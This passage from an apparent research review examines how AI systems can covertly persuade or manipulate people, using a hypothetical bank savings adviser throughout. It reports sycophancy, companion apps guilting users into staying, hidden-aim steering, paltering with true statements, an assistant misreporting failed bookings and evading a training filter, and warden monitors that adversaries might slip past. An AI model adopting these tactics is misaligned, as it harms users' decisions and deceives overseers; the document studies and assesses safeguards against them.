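Covert argument may work as well as open argument but have a small average effect because few people raised the subject. It is also possible that most people raised the subject and covert argument hardly works. Anyone who wants to apply the result to another system needs to know which explanation is right.

A client opens her savings adviser to talk about savings, so f is close to 1. If Kalla's average effect was small mainly because the policy seldom came up, the same covert technique could shift her opinion of a fund by about ten times that average. The large effects in Google DeepMind's financial studies, where every conversation was about the funds, suggest that this is at least part of the reason Kalla's average was small.

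A deployer could also increase f. Kalla's chatbot waited for the subject to arise, but an interface could introduce it, though this might make users suspicious. The deployer could also give the interface something to promote in every conversation. Tang and colleagues built an advertising system that promoted products even when users asked for a meal plan or a cover letter.

### One policy opinion and other decisions

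Kalla's chatbot argued against a view people already held, whereas a client choosing her first share fund may have no view and is consulting the adviser to form one.

Voters also have more time than buyers to change their minds before they act. A voter persuaded in September can reconsider before November. A client who buys a fund ten minutes after the conversation still owns it if her enthusiasm fades by the weekend, and she may have to pay a fee to sell it. Some health decisions are easy to reverse, such as taking a useless supplement, but someone who delays seeing a doctor about a lump can't get those months back.

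In other ways, personal decisions may be harder to influence. People have more reason to check a claim when their own savings are at stake. Even in Google DeepMind's financial studies, the hidden aim changed people's preferences much more than their willingness to stake money.

A bank could measure its own adviser's influence without harming anyone. It could take two funds of equal merit, instruct the adviser to favour one with a random half of its clients and the other with the rest, and compare what the two groups bought. Unlike Kalla's result, the difference would measure influence on people who came to the interface with a decision to make.

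### The gap between experiments and elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued more generally that AI's success in persuasion experiments had not carried over to the real world. He accepts that the experiments show great persuasive ability. He also cites a 2025 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, which found that AI was on average about as persuasive as people. The results varied widely, mostly with the model, the topic and whether the AI conversed or wrote a single message. Newer models have since been more persuasive than people in live conversation.

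Tadepalli objects that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so their influence should be visible, but he finds no evidence of it. He thinks this gap between test scores and real influence matters beyond politics, because persuasion is one of the few skills without a clear right answer for which people can compare test results with real events. If high scores do not predict real performance in persuasion, they may not predict it in other work that is hard to grade, such as AI research.

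Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view she already holds is harder still.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, built this problem into their estimates. They follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The fraction of a population that a campaign persuades is then

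persuaded = fraction who receive the message × fraction of those who accept it

If 2 per cent of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and 10 per cent of those change their minds, the campaign has persuaded two voters in a thousand. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the number of voters who talk to it would raise that to four.

According to Simon, the researchers estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with traditional methods. A campaign with $100,000 could therefore persuade about 1,300 to 2,100 voters with chatbots, compared with 1,000 with traditional methods. The saving is useful but modest, given how little a chatbot conversation costs.

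People may also dislike the approach itself. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to imagine that a campaign had contacted them about an issue they cared about. In some versions, an AI chatbot tried to change their opinion by adapting its arguments to what they said. The paper reports that people judged the outreach less favourably if it tried to persuade them, and also if it used AI. They were responding to a description and might react differently to a friendly text message, but someone who resents such a message can easily ignore it.

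However, election results are a poor way to detect persuasion. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that sponsors, mostly Republican, spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 US midterms. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted. But AI could have changed voters' minds before they were polled, so a result that matches the polls does not show that it had no effect. The advertisements were also pictures and videos, some too absurd to believe, so their apparent failure is weak evidence about how persuasive a conversation can be.

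Experts interviewed by CNA also warned that some covert operations might not have come to light. That is a fair reply to Tadepalli, but it is not evidence that successful operations exist.

The gap may exist because people change their answers in experiments without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) makes this less convincing, since it found that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. In the experiment with professional canvassers, AI also persuaded people to give away more real money. These findings fit better with Simon's explanation that AI seldom gets anyone's attention for long enough.

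The researchers who ran the canvassing experiment, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), think the remaining question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" AI will persuade people. Sceptics currently have the stronger argument about election campaigns, and their main reason is that campaigns must compete for people's attention. That reason does not apply to a company whose assistant people open every morning because they need answers.

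Researchers at the University of Zurich spent months covertly posting AI-generated comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the AI posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. To personalise replies, another model inferred users' age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained that nobody had consented to it. The researchers defended it as low-risk and valuable but decided not to publish the results, so the experiment offers no reliable estimate of how persuasive the comments were.

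### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Some US campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems in which a language model answers voters using speeches, press releases and other approved material that the campaign supplies. In the version sold by Vector Political, a Democratic firm, a second model checks each answer before the voter receives it. A system from another company, Convos.ai, also scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign).

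The scores and transcripts go back to the campaign, which uses them to decide whom to contact again, so the chatbot collects information about voters as well as giving them information. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, recalled a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and wrote that she had never told anyone before. She knew she was talking to a digital assistant, but she may not have known who would read the conversation.

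Most states do not require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, said his campaign disclosed its use of AI at the start of each conversation. In a Convos.ai demonstration, the chatbot introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team" and called itself a digital assistant only when a journalist asked whether it was a campaign worker.

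The reply rates fit Simon's argument about attention. Parsi's campaign sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, or 1.7 per cent. Vector sent more than 3 million and had over 35,000, or about 1.2 per cent. Santalucia said that 10 to 20 per cent of people who replied stayed in the conversation for at least an hour, far longer than most conversations in the experiments.

Laboratory results give a rough idea of the effect these conversations could have. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand said that about one in 25 participants in the US election experiment changed how they intended to vote, and that a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. If the same proportions applied to campaign texts, Parsi's 400 conversations would change about 16 people's intentions, with perhaps five of those changes remaining after a month. Vector's 35,000 would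 change about 1,400, with perhaps 470 remaining.

The real figures could be higher or lower. People who spend an hour with a chatbot may be more open to persuasion than paid participants, or they may already be supporters who enjoy talking to it. Rand also pointed out that voting intentions are not votes. A campaign could find out more by texting a random half of its list and polling both halves later. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns still seemed to be experimenting with the technology, so its limited effect so far may be weak evidence about later elections.

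### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A developer can also unintentionally change how a model influences people. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

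OpenAI said it had combined several changes to the model's training, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Williams and colleagues had demonstrated a similar mechanism with simulated users, whereas OpenAI's ratings came from real users.

Before release, the model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

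OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so its account is an informed diagnosis, not proof that they caused the problem. It is also unclear from the episode how many people acted on bad advice. But the episode shows that a model can become more sycophantic while the measures a company watches remain favourable, as in the invented example of the bank. People noticed this change quickly because the flattery was obvious. They would be much less likely to notice if a savings adviser became slightly too ready to approve of clients' plans.

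### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

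A savings client could suffer any of these even if her adviser had no hidden aim. She might come to believe that a fund cannot lose money. She might accept the adviser's view that a sensible person puts growth before security, although security matters more to her. Or she might send the bank an instruction drafted by the adviser before she had checked whether it expressed what she wanted.

Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, which rarely show what people believed or did afterwards. The researchers therefore mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. An analysis tool called Clio rated the conversations and summarized similar ones, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

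Severe disempowerment potential was rare. Its most common form, in which a conversation could seriously distort the user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The researchers also found signs of severe user vulnerability, which could make disempowerment more likely, in about one conversation in 300. Disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about personal matters, such as relationships, lifestyle and health.

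When the behaviour is this uncommon, even a small error rate can distort the estimate. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 had severe potential, and the tool wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others. The measured rate would be about one in 1,000, and half of the flagged conversations would be mistakes. The content of the flagged conversations is therefore more informative than the exact rate.

In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or users' claims to a grand spiritual identity, with emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. One group of users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude included emojis and told the users to wait three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send the messages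 with little or no change.

Another group treated Claude as an authority whose permission they needed, including for financial decisions. These users often asked Claude to direct them, and Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone is not always harmful. But a user who asks an adviser to decide for her gives up much of her protection against any hidden aim the adviser may have.

The researchers also found some evidence of actual harm. A few users had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed. Others regretted sending messages the AI had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

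Among Claude.ai conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Williams and colleagues had to assume that some users would reward harmful replies, and these ratings suggest that real users sometimes do.

Sharma and colleagues then examined a preference model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Its scores serve as the reward when a language model is trained. Its developers had trained it to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly, but on invented test prompts it sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score. Training a language model on such scores would not reliably stop it from giving disempowering replies.

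In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 that month, but the researchers do not attribute the increase to these models. The kind of people who left ratings may have changed, or people may have begun to trust AI with more personal matters.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

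Companion apps offer an AI friend, partner or confidant. Many earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or extras, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave.

The study first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23.2 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those with two newer companion apps. Among people who had exchanged many messages, the rate could exceed 50 per cent. The most involved users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to respond.

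The researchers then tested six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.ai. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, 37 per cent of the apps' replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies implied that the user should feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie that the companion had just taken.

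The replies came from commercial apps, but no person was trying to leave. To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,300 US adults held conversations in a controlled setting. The most effective replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times.

Fourteen times as many messages can still be a small number. If people normally sent one message after every five goodbyes, a 14-fold increase would bring that to fewer than three per goodbye. The reasons people stayed are more worrying than the number of messages they sent. They continued because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. A company that measured its app's success by time spent would count an irritated user's protest as engagement.

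These tactics also had drawbacks for the companies. Participants were more likely to consider the app manipulative, say they would stop using it, and criticise it to others, especially when its language was needy or coercive. A company that tracked only the length of conversations could miss these reactions until users left for good.

The audit cannot show whether the replies came from a company's instructions, from training that rewarded long conversations, or from imitation of how people talk in films and novels. With an AI savings adviser, the equivalent of a goodbye is the client saying she wants to think overnight before deciding. If the adviser replies, "Before you go, there's one thing about this fund," that could be an important warning or a way to keep her from leaving, depending on what follows.

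AI systems other than companions may also put pressure on people. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressured a software maintainer.

### Delusions after heavy use

Psychiatrists have reported patients who developed delusions after talking with a chatbot for long periods. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Søren Østergaard and others that links extended use to delusional beliefs and later harm. The suspected mechanism is an extreme form of sycophancy. A person mentions a strange idea, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the person returns with a stronger version of it. A friend would probably express doubt at some point, or at least end the conversation.

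In a 2025 case, Joseph Pierre and other psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, treated a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis. She had come to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which had told her she was not crazy. She had also been losing sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The chatbot may have caused the delusion, strengthened one that was already forming, or merely supplied its subject.

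Case reports can't distinguish these possibilities, because they describe people who became ill and leave out heavy users who did not. Coincidence alone would produce many cases. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to Sharma and colleagues. If two in 10,000 of them developed a psychotic illness each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 160,000 people, some of whom would have been talking to a chatbot for hours a day.

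Psychosis can also lead to heavy chatbot use. Someone in the early stages may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and become absorbed in an idea, all of which leave more time for a chatbot that is available at any hour. By the time a doctor sees her, the long conversations and the delusion have developed over the same period.

Transcripts can help establish the order of events. The case for influence is stronger if the chatbot introduced the false belief, or argued the patient back into it after she had begun to doubt it, than if it only agreed with something she had believed for months. The conversations on Claude.ai show that a model sometimes endorses such beliefs, but they do not show which users were ill. To estimate how often chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to follow heavy and light users who were similar at the start and count the new cases of delusions in each group.

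## Tests of safeguards

Developers and deployers can try to limit a language interface's influence by instructing the model, warning users, monitoring the conversation, or changing the system around the model. Researchers have tested the first three on people, but they have much less evidence about changes to the design of hybrid systems.

### An instruction to be accurate

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the model's instructions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such a sentence in four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. The model was allowed to invent evidence in three of the experiments,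 and in the other its instructions required accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
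| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made no clear difference to GPT-4o, which tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations when told to. The accuracy instruction removed more than half of the effect of promoting a theory but did not clearly reduce the effect of arguing against one. It therefore made the model only slightly less useful when the facts supported its argument.

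Part of the improvement came from conversations in which GPT-4o did not follow its instructions. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory accurately, it did not promote the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, promotion had 64 per cent of its usual effect.

The comparison is exploratory. Costello and colleagues recruited the people in the accuracy experiment separately instead of assigning them at random, and they were about 11 years younger on average than those who talked to standard GPT-4o. Age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, so the age difference probably matters little.

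GPT-5.2 resisted without an accuracy instruction. When it was told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 per cent. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. A developer can evidently build a model that resists a deployer's simple instruction to mislead users. But most of these theories were plainly false, which gave the model something to object to. It might not object to a bank's instruction to favour the bank's own share fund, because following that instruction need not involve any falsehood.

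A model can also follow an accuracy rule and still mislead by selecting which true statements to make. The most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. Costello and colleagues attribute the effect that survived the accuracy instruction to "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead. An accuracy rule applies to each statement separately, so it would not stop the savings adviser from reporting a portfolio's average gain and leaving out the loss in a bad year. The adviser in the Bayesian model of persuasion also sold unsuitable funds without saying anything false.

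Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory were then told that the AI had probably given them false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the specific claims. This correction lowered belief by 19.2 points among those who had talked to the unsafeguarded GPT-4o and by 15.4 among those who had talked to the standard version, leaving it slightly below where it had started. Conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came at once and the correcting model had the full conversation and the first model's instructions. A savings client may learn the truth only after she has bought the fund. If the adviser misled her with true statements, there may also be no false claim to rebut.

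### AI labels, warnings and disclosed aims

Labelling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They labelled the message as written by an expert AI, as written by a human expert, or not at all. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (uncertainty range −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

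That experiment used single written messages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversation and compared them with disclosure of the model's aim. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a recent OpenAI model that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation. It rose by 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label and a card quoting the model's instructions, including the side it would take, its method and the order to hide its goal.

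People learned almost nothing new from the label, since at least 98 per cent of every group knew they were talking to an AI. A savings client also knows that her adviser is an AI, but she cannot see the bank's instructions to it.

A less specific warning may be enough. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, not yet peer reviewed, warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48 per cent. The pooled reduction was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations had moved people less than in many other studies. Telling participants which side the model would argue for had no measurable additional effect. In a political argument, though,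 the model's side is obvious after a reply or two. A client may never work out which fund her adviser prefers, so naming the fund and the commission may matter more.

Disclosure did much less in an experiment about shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to receive afterwards. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". When a chatbot had instructions to promote these books without disclosing it, 61.2 per cent of people chose one. When people also received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, 55.5 per cent did. This 5.7-point difference could be due to chance. The published standard errors are consistent with a true reduction of up to about 12 points, but even that would leave the rate far above the 20 per cent expected from random choice.

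Readers had little reason to resist, because the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others. They also had no settled opinion to defend, unlike people discussing politics. A client choosing her first share fund has no settled opinion either, but she has far more to lose, so neither experiment predicts her response well.

Warnings can also make people discount good information. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT truthfully argue against popular misconceptions about economics. A message saying that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made the corrections 28 per cent less effective and slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots. Orchinik and Rand used a less hostile, general warning about persuasion and found no significant loss of trust, but they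 did not test whether warned participants also discounted balanced advice. A savings client who discounted such advice might ignore an honest adviser's warning about losses.

Training users is a more demanding alternative. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who first played the part of a language model being trained were less likely to be persuaded by an AI afterwards, with an odds ratio of 0.58. If half of untrained people would be persuaded, that ratio implies that about 37 per cent of trained people would be. The result was only just statistically significant. A bank using this safeguard would also have to persuade its clients to complete the exercise.

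### A second model that advises the user

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads the conversation as it happens and so, unlike a warning given in advance, can respond to what the adviser says. After each of the adviser's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences with one suggested action. It cannot block or rewrite anything, and it has no access to the adviser's private reasoning.

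Each of 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help. They hired a candidate, gave a coding assistant access to files, picked a business strategy and chose one of three simulated funds. In two of these decisions, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden aim. For example, an AI broker steered people towards a fund that earned it high fees.

The AI with a hidden aim got the decision it wanted 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The drop was largest in the investment task, at 45 percentage points, and smallest in the hiring task, at 19 points, where it could be due to chance.

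When the AI had no hidden aim, people with a warden also made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated honest advice about expected returns as possible manipulation and encouraged people's worries about the worst case.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. If m is the fraction of conversations in which the AI has a hidden aim, the warden prevents 0.35m bad decisions per conversation and spoils 0.086(1 − m) good ones. The two are equal when

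m = 0.086 / (0.35 + 0.086) ≈ 0.20

If all these decisions matter equally, a warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm as a spoiled one, the threshold falls to about one in 40. The calculation somewhat understates the warden's benefit, because some of the "spoiled" decisions did no damage. For instance, people who refused to give the coding assistant a whole folder often offered it the specific files it needed.

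Users also need a reason to trust the warden. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although it was sometimes wrong. A client who cannot tell whether her adviser is misleading her will have similar trouble judging the warden. A bank that supplies the warden could instruct it to overlook the bank's own fund. An outside company would have to read her financial conversations, and might have its own products to sell. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running the warden on a local model to protect privacy, and caution that it could be biased against some groups or values.

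Small models may be good enough to act as wardens. In simulations where language models played the users, adversaries succeeded in 34.7 per cent of conversations without a warden. A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut this to 13.5 per cent, and one as capable as the adversary cut it to 10.8 per cent. Adversaries succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could give reasons than when it could only send a fixed warning. However, simulated users followed the warden's advice more closely than people did.

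The adversaries in these tests had not been trained against a warden. When Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations during training, their booking assistant learned a subtler tactic that the filter missed. An interface trained with a warden might also learn tactics that the warden misses. A warden that reads only the conversation would also miss an error in the client's recorded attitude to risk, or a commission in the optimiser's formula.

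The timing and form of the alerts seem to matter. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a similar monitor, tested with 150 people. Alerts at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. The other three versions, which warned people beforehand or added a step to make them stop and think, had no statistically clear effect. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed small benefits. Four-fifths of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves.

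A useful conversation can continue after an alert. In one case in *Safety Nudges* (2026), a chatbot proposed an investment plan with an expected return, and an automatic warning about the personalised advice appeared. The participant called the warning helpful, continued the conversation, and said they would consult a professional before acting.

### Showing the optimiser's output

In a hybrid system, the deployer can also change the parts around the language model. The savings adviser can influence its client through the questions it asks, the way it records her answers, the options it presents, its wording and its replies to objections. Each design change below covers only some of these forms of influence.

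The bank could show the optimiser's inputs and results in a plain table beside the adviser's prose. The table would include when the client needs her money, the average gain, the loss in a bad year and a few portfolios that score almost as well. This would help her notice a badly recorded answer, a narrow choice of options or one-sided wording. If the table also listed the assumptions that replaced missing answers, she could correct a wrong one, such as "money needed in: 20 years". The table would not reveal a commission in the optimiser's formula.

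Links between the prose and the data make such checks easier. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had language models insert references to fields in a data table as they wrote, so that readers could trace figures to their source. In a study, these references made the text easier for people to check. *Traceable Text* (2024) applies the same idea to summaries, linking individual phrases to passages in the original document.

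*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard that explained an AI system's predictions with a conversational interface that did the same job. The conversation gave people a better understanding and more trust, but users of both relied on the system too much, and more so when a language model powered the conversation. Putting figures beside the adviser's prose therefore lets careful clients find errors, but clients may still not check. It also fills the screen with numbers that many clients hoped to avoid by using the adviser.

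### Checking the prose automatically

A program could make the comparison before the client sees the reply. If the loss in a crash is £7,000 in the optimiser's output but £700 in the draft, the program would reject the draft. It would also catch an adviser that reported a failed order as complete, as the booking assistant did with failed bookings.

The program could enforce two conditions. Let R be the set of facts in the reply, O the facts in the optimiser's output, and Q the facts that every client must receive. The reply passes if

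R ⊆ O and Q ⊆ R

The left-hand condition requires everything the adviser reports from the optimiser to be correct, which is all an accuracy rule requires. The right-hand condition also requires the adviser to report everything essential. If Q includes the loss in a bad year, the adviser can't mention only the average gain. Someone other than the bank's sales team should decide what belongs in Q.

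This check is an untested proposal for the savings adviser. The closest precedent is Cicero's filter, which caught 65 per cent of messages that contradicted the plan. The adviser's figures should be easier to compare with the data than Cicero's promises about fleets were with its plan. The check would cover the adviser's wording and the factual part of its replies to objections, but not its tone. It would also let through an accurate report of a portfolio based on the wrong γ. It would cause some delay, make replies longer, and occasionally reject good explanations that the program could not match to the data.

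### Keeping sales goals out of the interface

The book experiment comes close to testing what happens when a deployer removes the sales goal from the language model. In one version, the chatbot described every book neutrally, and the system favoured sponsored books only by placing them first. In that version, 26.8 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent when the chatbot had instructions to promote them. Leaving out those instructions removed about five-sixths of the excess in sponsored choices over what random choice would produce.

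Users seem to have lost little. They rated the neutral chatbot's service more highly than that of an ordinary search page, so a conversation can be pleasant and useful without a sales pitch. The cost falls mainly on the seller, who might recover it through higher fees.

For the savings adviser, this change would remove one motive for slanted questions, options, wording and replies to objections. It would not prevent honest mistakes in them. The sales goal could also still influence the advice from outside the language model, since that is where the order of the books in the neutral version came from. The bank would also have to remove the commission from the optimiser's formula and avoid training the interface on sales, on time spent in conversation or on clients' approval alone.

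### Independent confirmation of large decisions

Before moving a large sum, the bank could ask the client to confirm the decision through a channel the adviser does not control. On a short form written in advance by people, she would state when she needs the money and how large a loss she could bear. If her answers implied a very different γ from the one on record, the bank would hold the order and ask a human adviser to call her. This proposal also lacks a direct test. It would mainly address poor questions and badly recorded answers, and a day's wait would weaken the effect of any pressure from the conversation.

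The form should probably ask about particular facts rather than whether she is sure. After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books had been sponsored and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points, from roughly a third. Knowing that a book was sponsored gives a reader no particular reason to dislike it. The correction in the conspiracy experiments addressed specific claims and reversed the whole effect, but the two tasks differ in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

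Delaying a £10,000 share purchase by a day costs the client about £1.10, because shares in the example return on average 4 percentage points a year more than savings. By comparison, investing with γ wrongly recorded as 2 instead of 5 costs her the equivalent of £450 a year. A bigger problem than the lost return is that the extra step would lead some clients to abandon a good plan and others to learn to fill in the form without reading it. A bank could limit both effects by asking for confirmation only when the sum is large or the decision is hard to reverse.

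## Developers' thresholds and legal limits

A bank that earns more when clients buy its share fund has little commercial reason to adopt these safeguards. Pressure to do so could come from the language model's developer or from the law. Developers disagree about whether persuasion is among the most serious risks of AI, and several new chatbot laws exclude ordinary customer service.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

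Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without added safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The company introduced one for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and still calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI counts.

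The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone exploits a persuasive model to cause large-scale harm. A savings adviser that costs each client a few hundred pounds a year would probably fall far short of that scale. The April 2026 version added a lower tier for harm that is significant but less than severe, but the tier covers only weapons and risks from misaligned models and automated AI research.

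The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level. When a model crosses it, the company assesses the model more closely and prepares a response plan, which may include monitoring or further safety training. If a model reaches the critical level itself, the company can release it to the public only after an internal body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessment can take into account whether rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tier but criticises the framework for its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement.

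Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people that, like the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, compared talking to a persuasive model with reading information on cards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective. The critical level concerns outcomes, so the company relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is close to it. A model could therefore use manipulative techniques more often without getting closer to the critical level.

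According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the model's highest odds ratio for changing beliefs was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's and below the alert threshold. If 35 per cent of people changed their minds after reading the cards, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 66 per cent did so after talking to the model. The model card does not give the value of the alert threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to it.

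The company has since released smaller models without publishing new manipulation figures in their model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), from September, relies on an assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reached none of the framework's levels.

These results may be weak evidence about savings advice. The Gemini 3 Pro test measured behaviour through donations and petitions, which suggests that its topics were political or social. In the financial studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the same model had an odds ratio of 4.76 on one measure of belief, though partly because the financial cards were weak.

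### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI once had a persuasion threshold too. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, released in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five tests a risk must now meet: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its published rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

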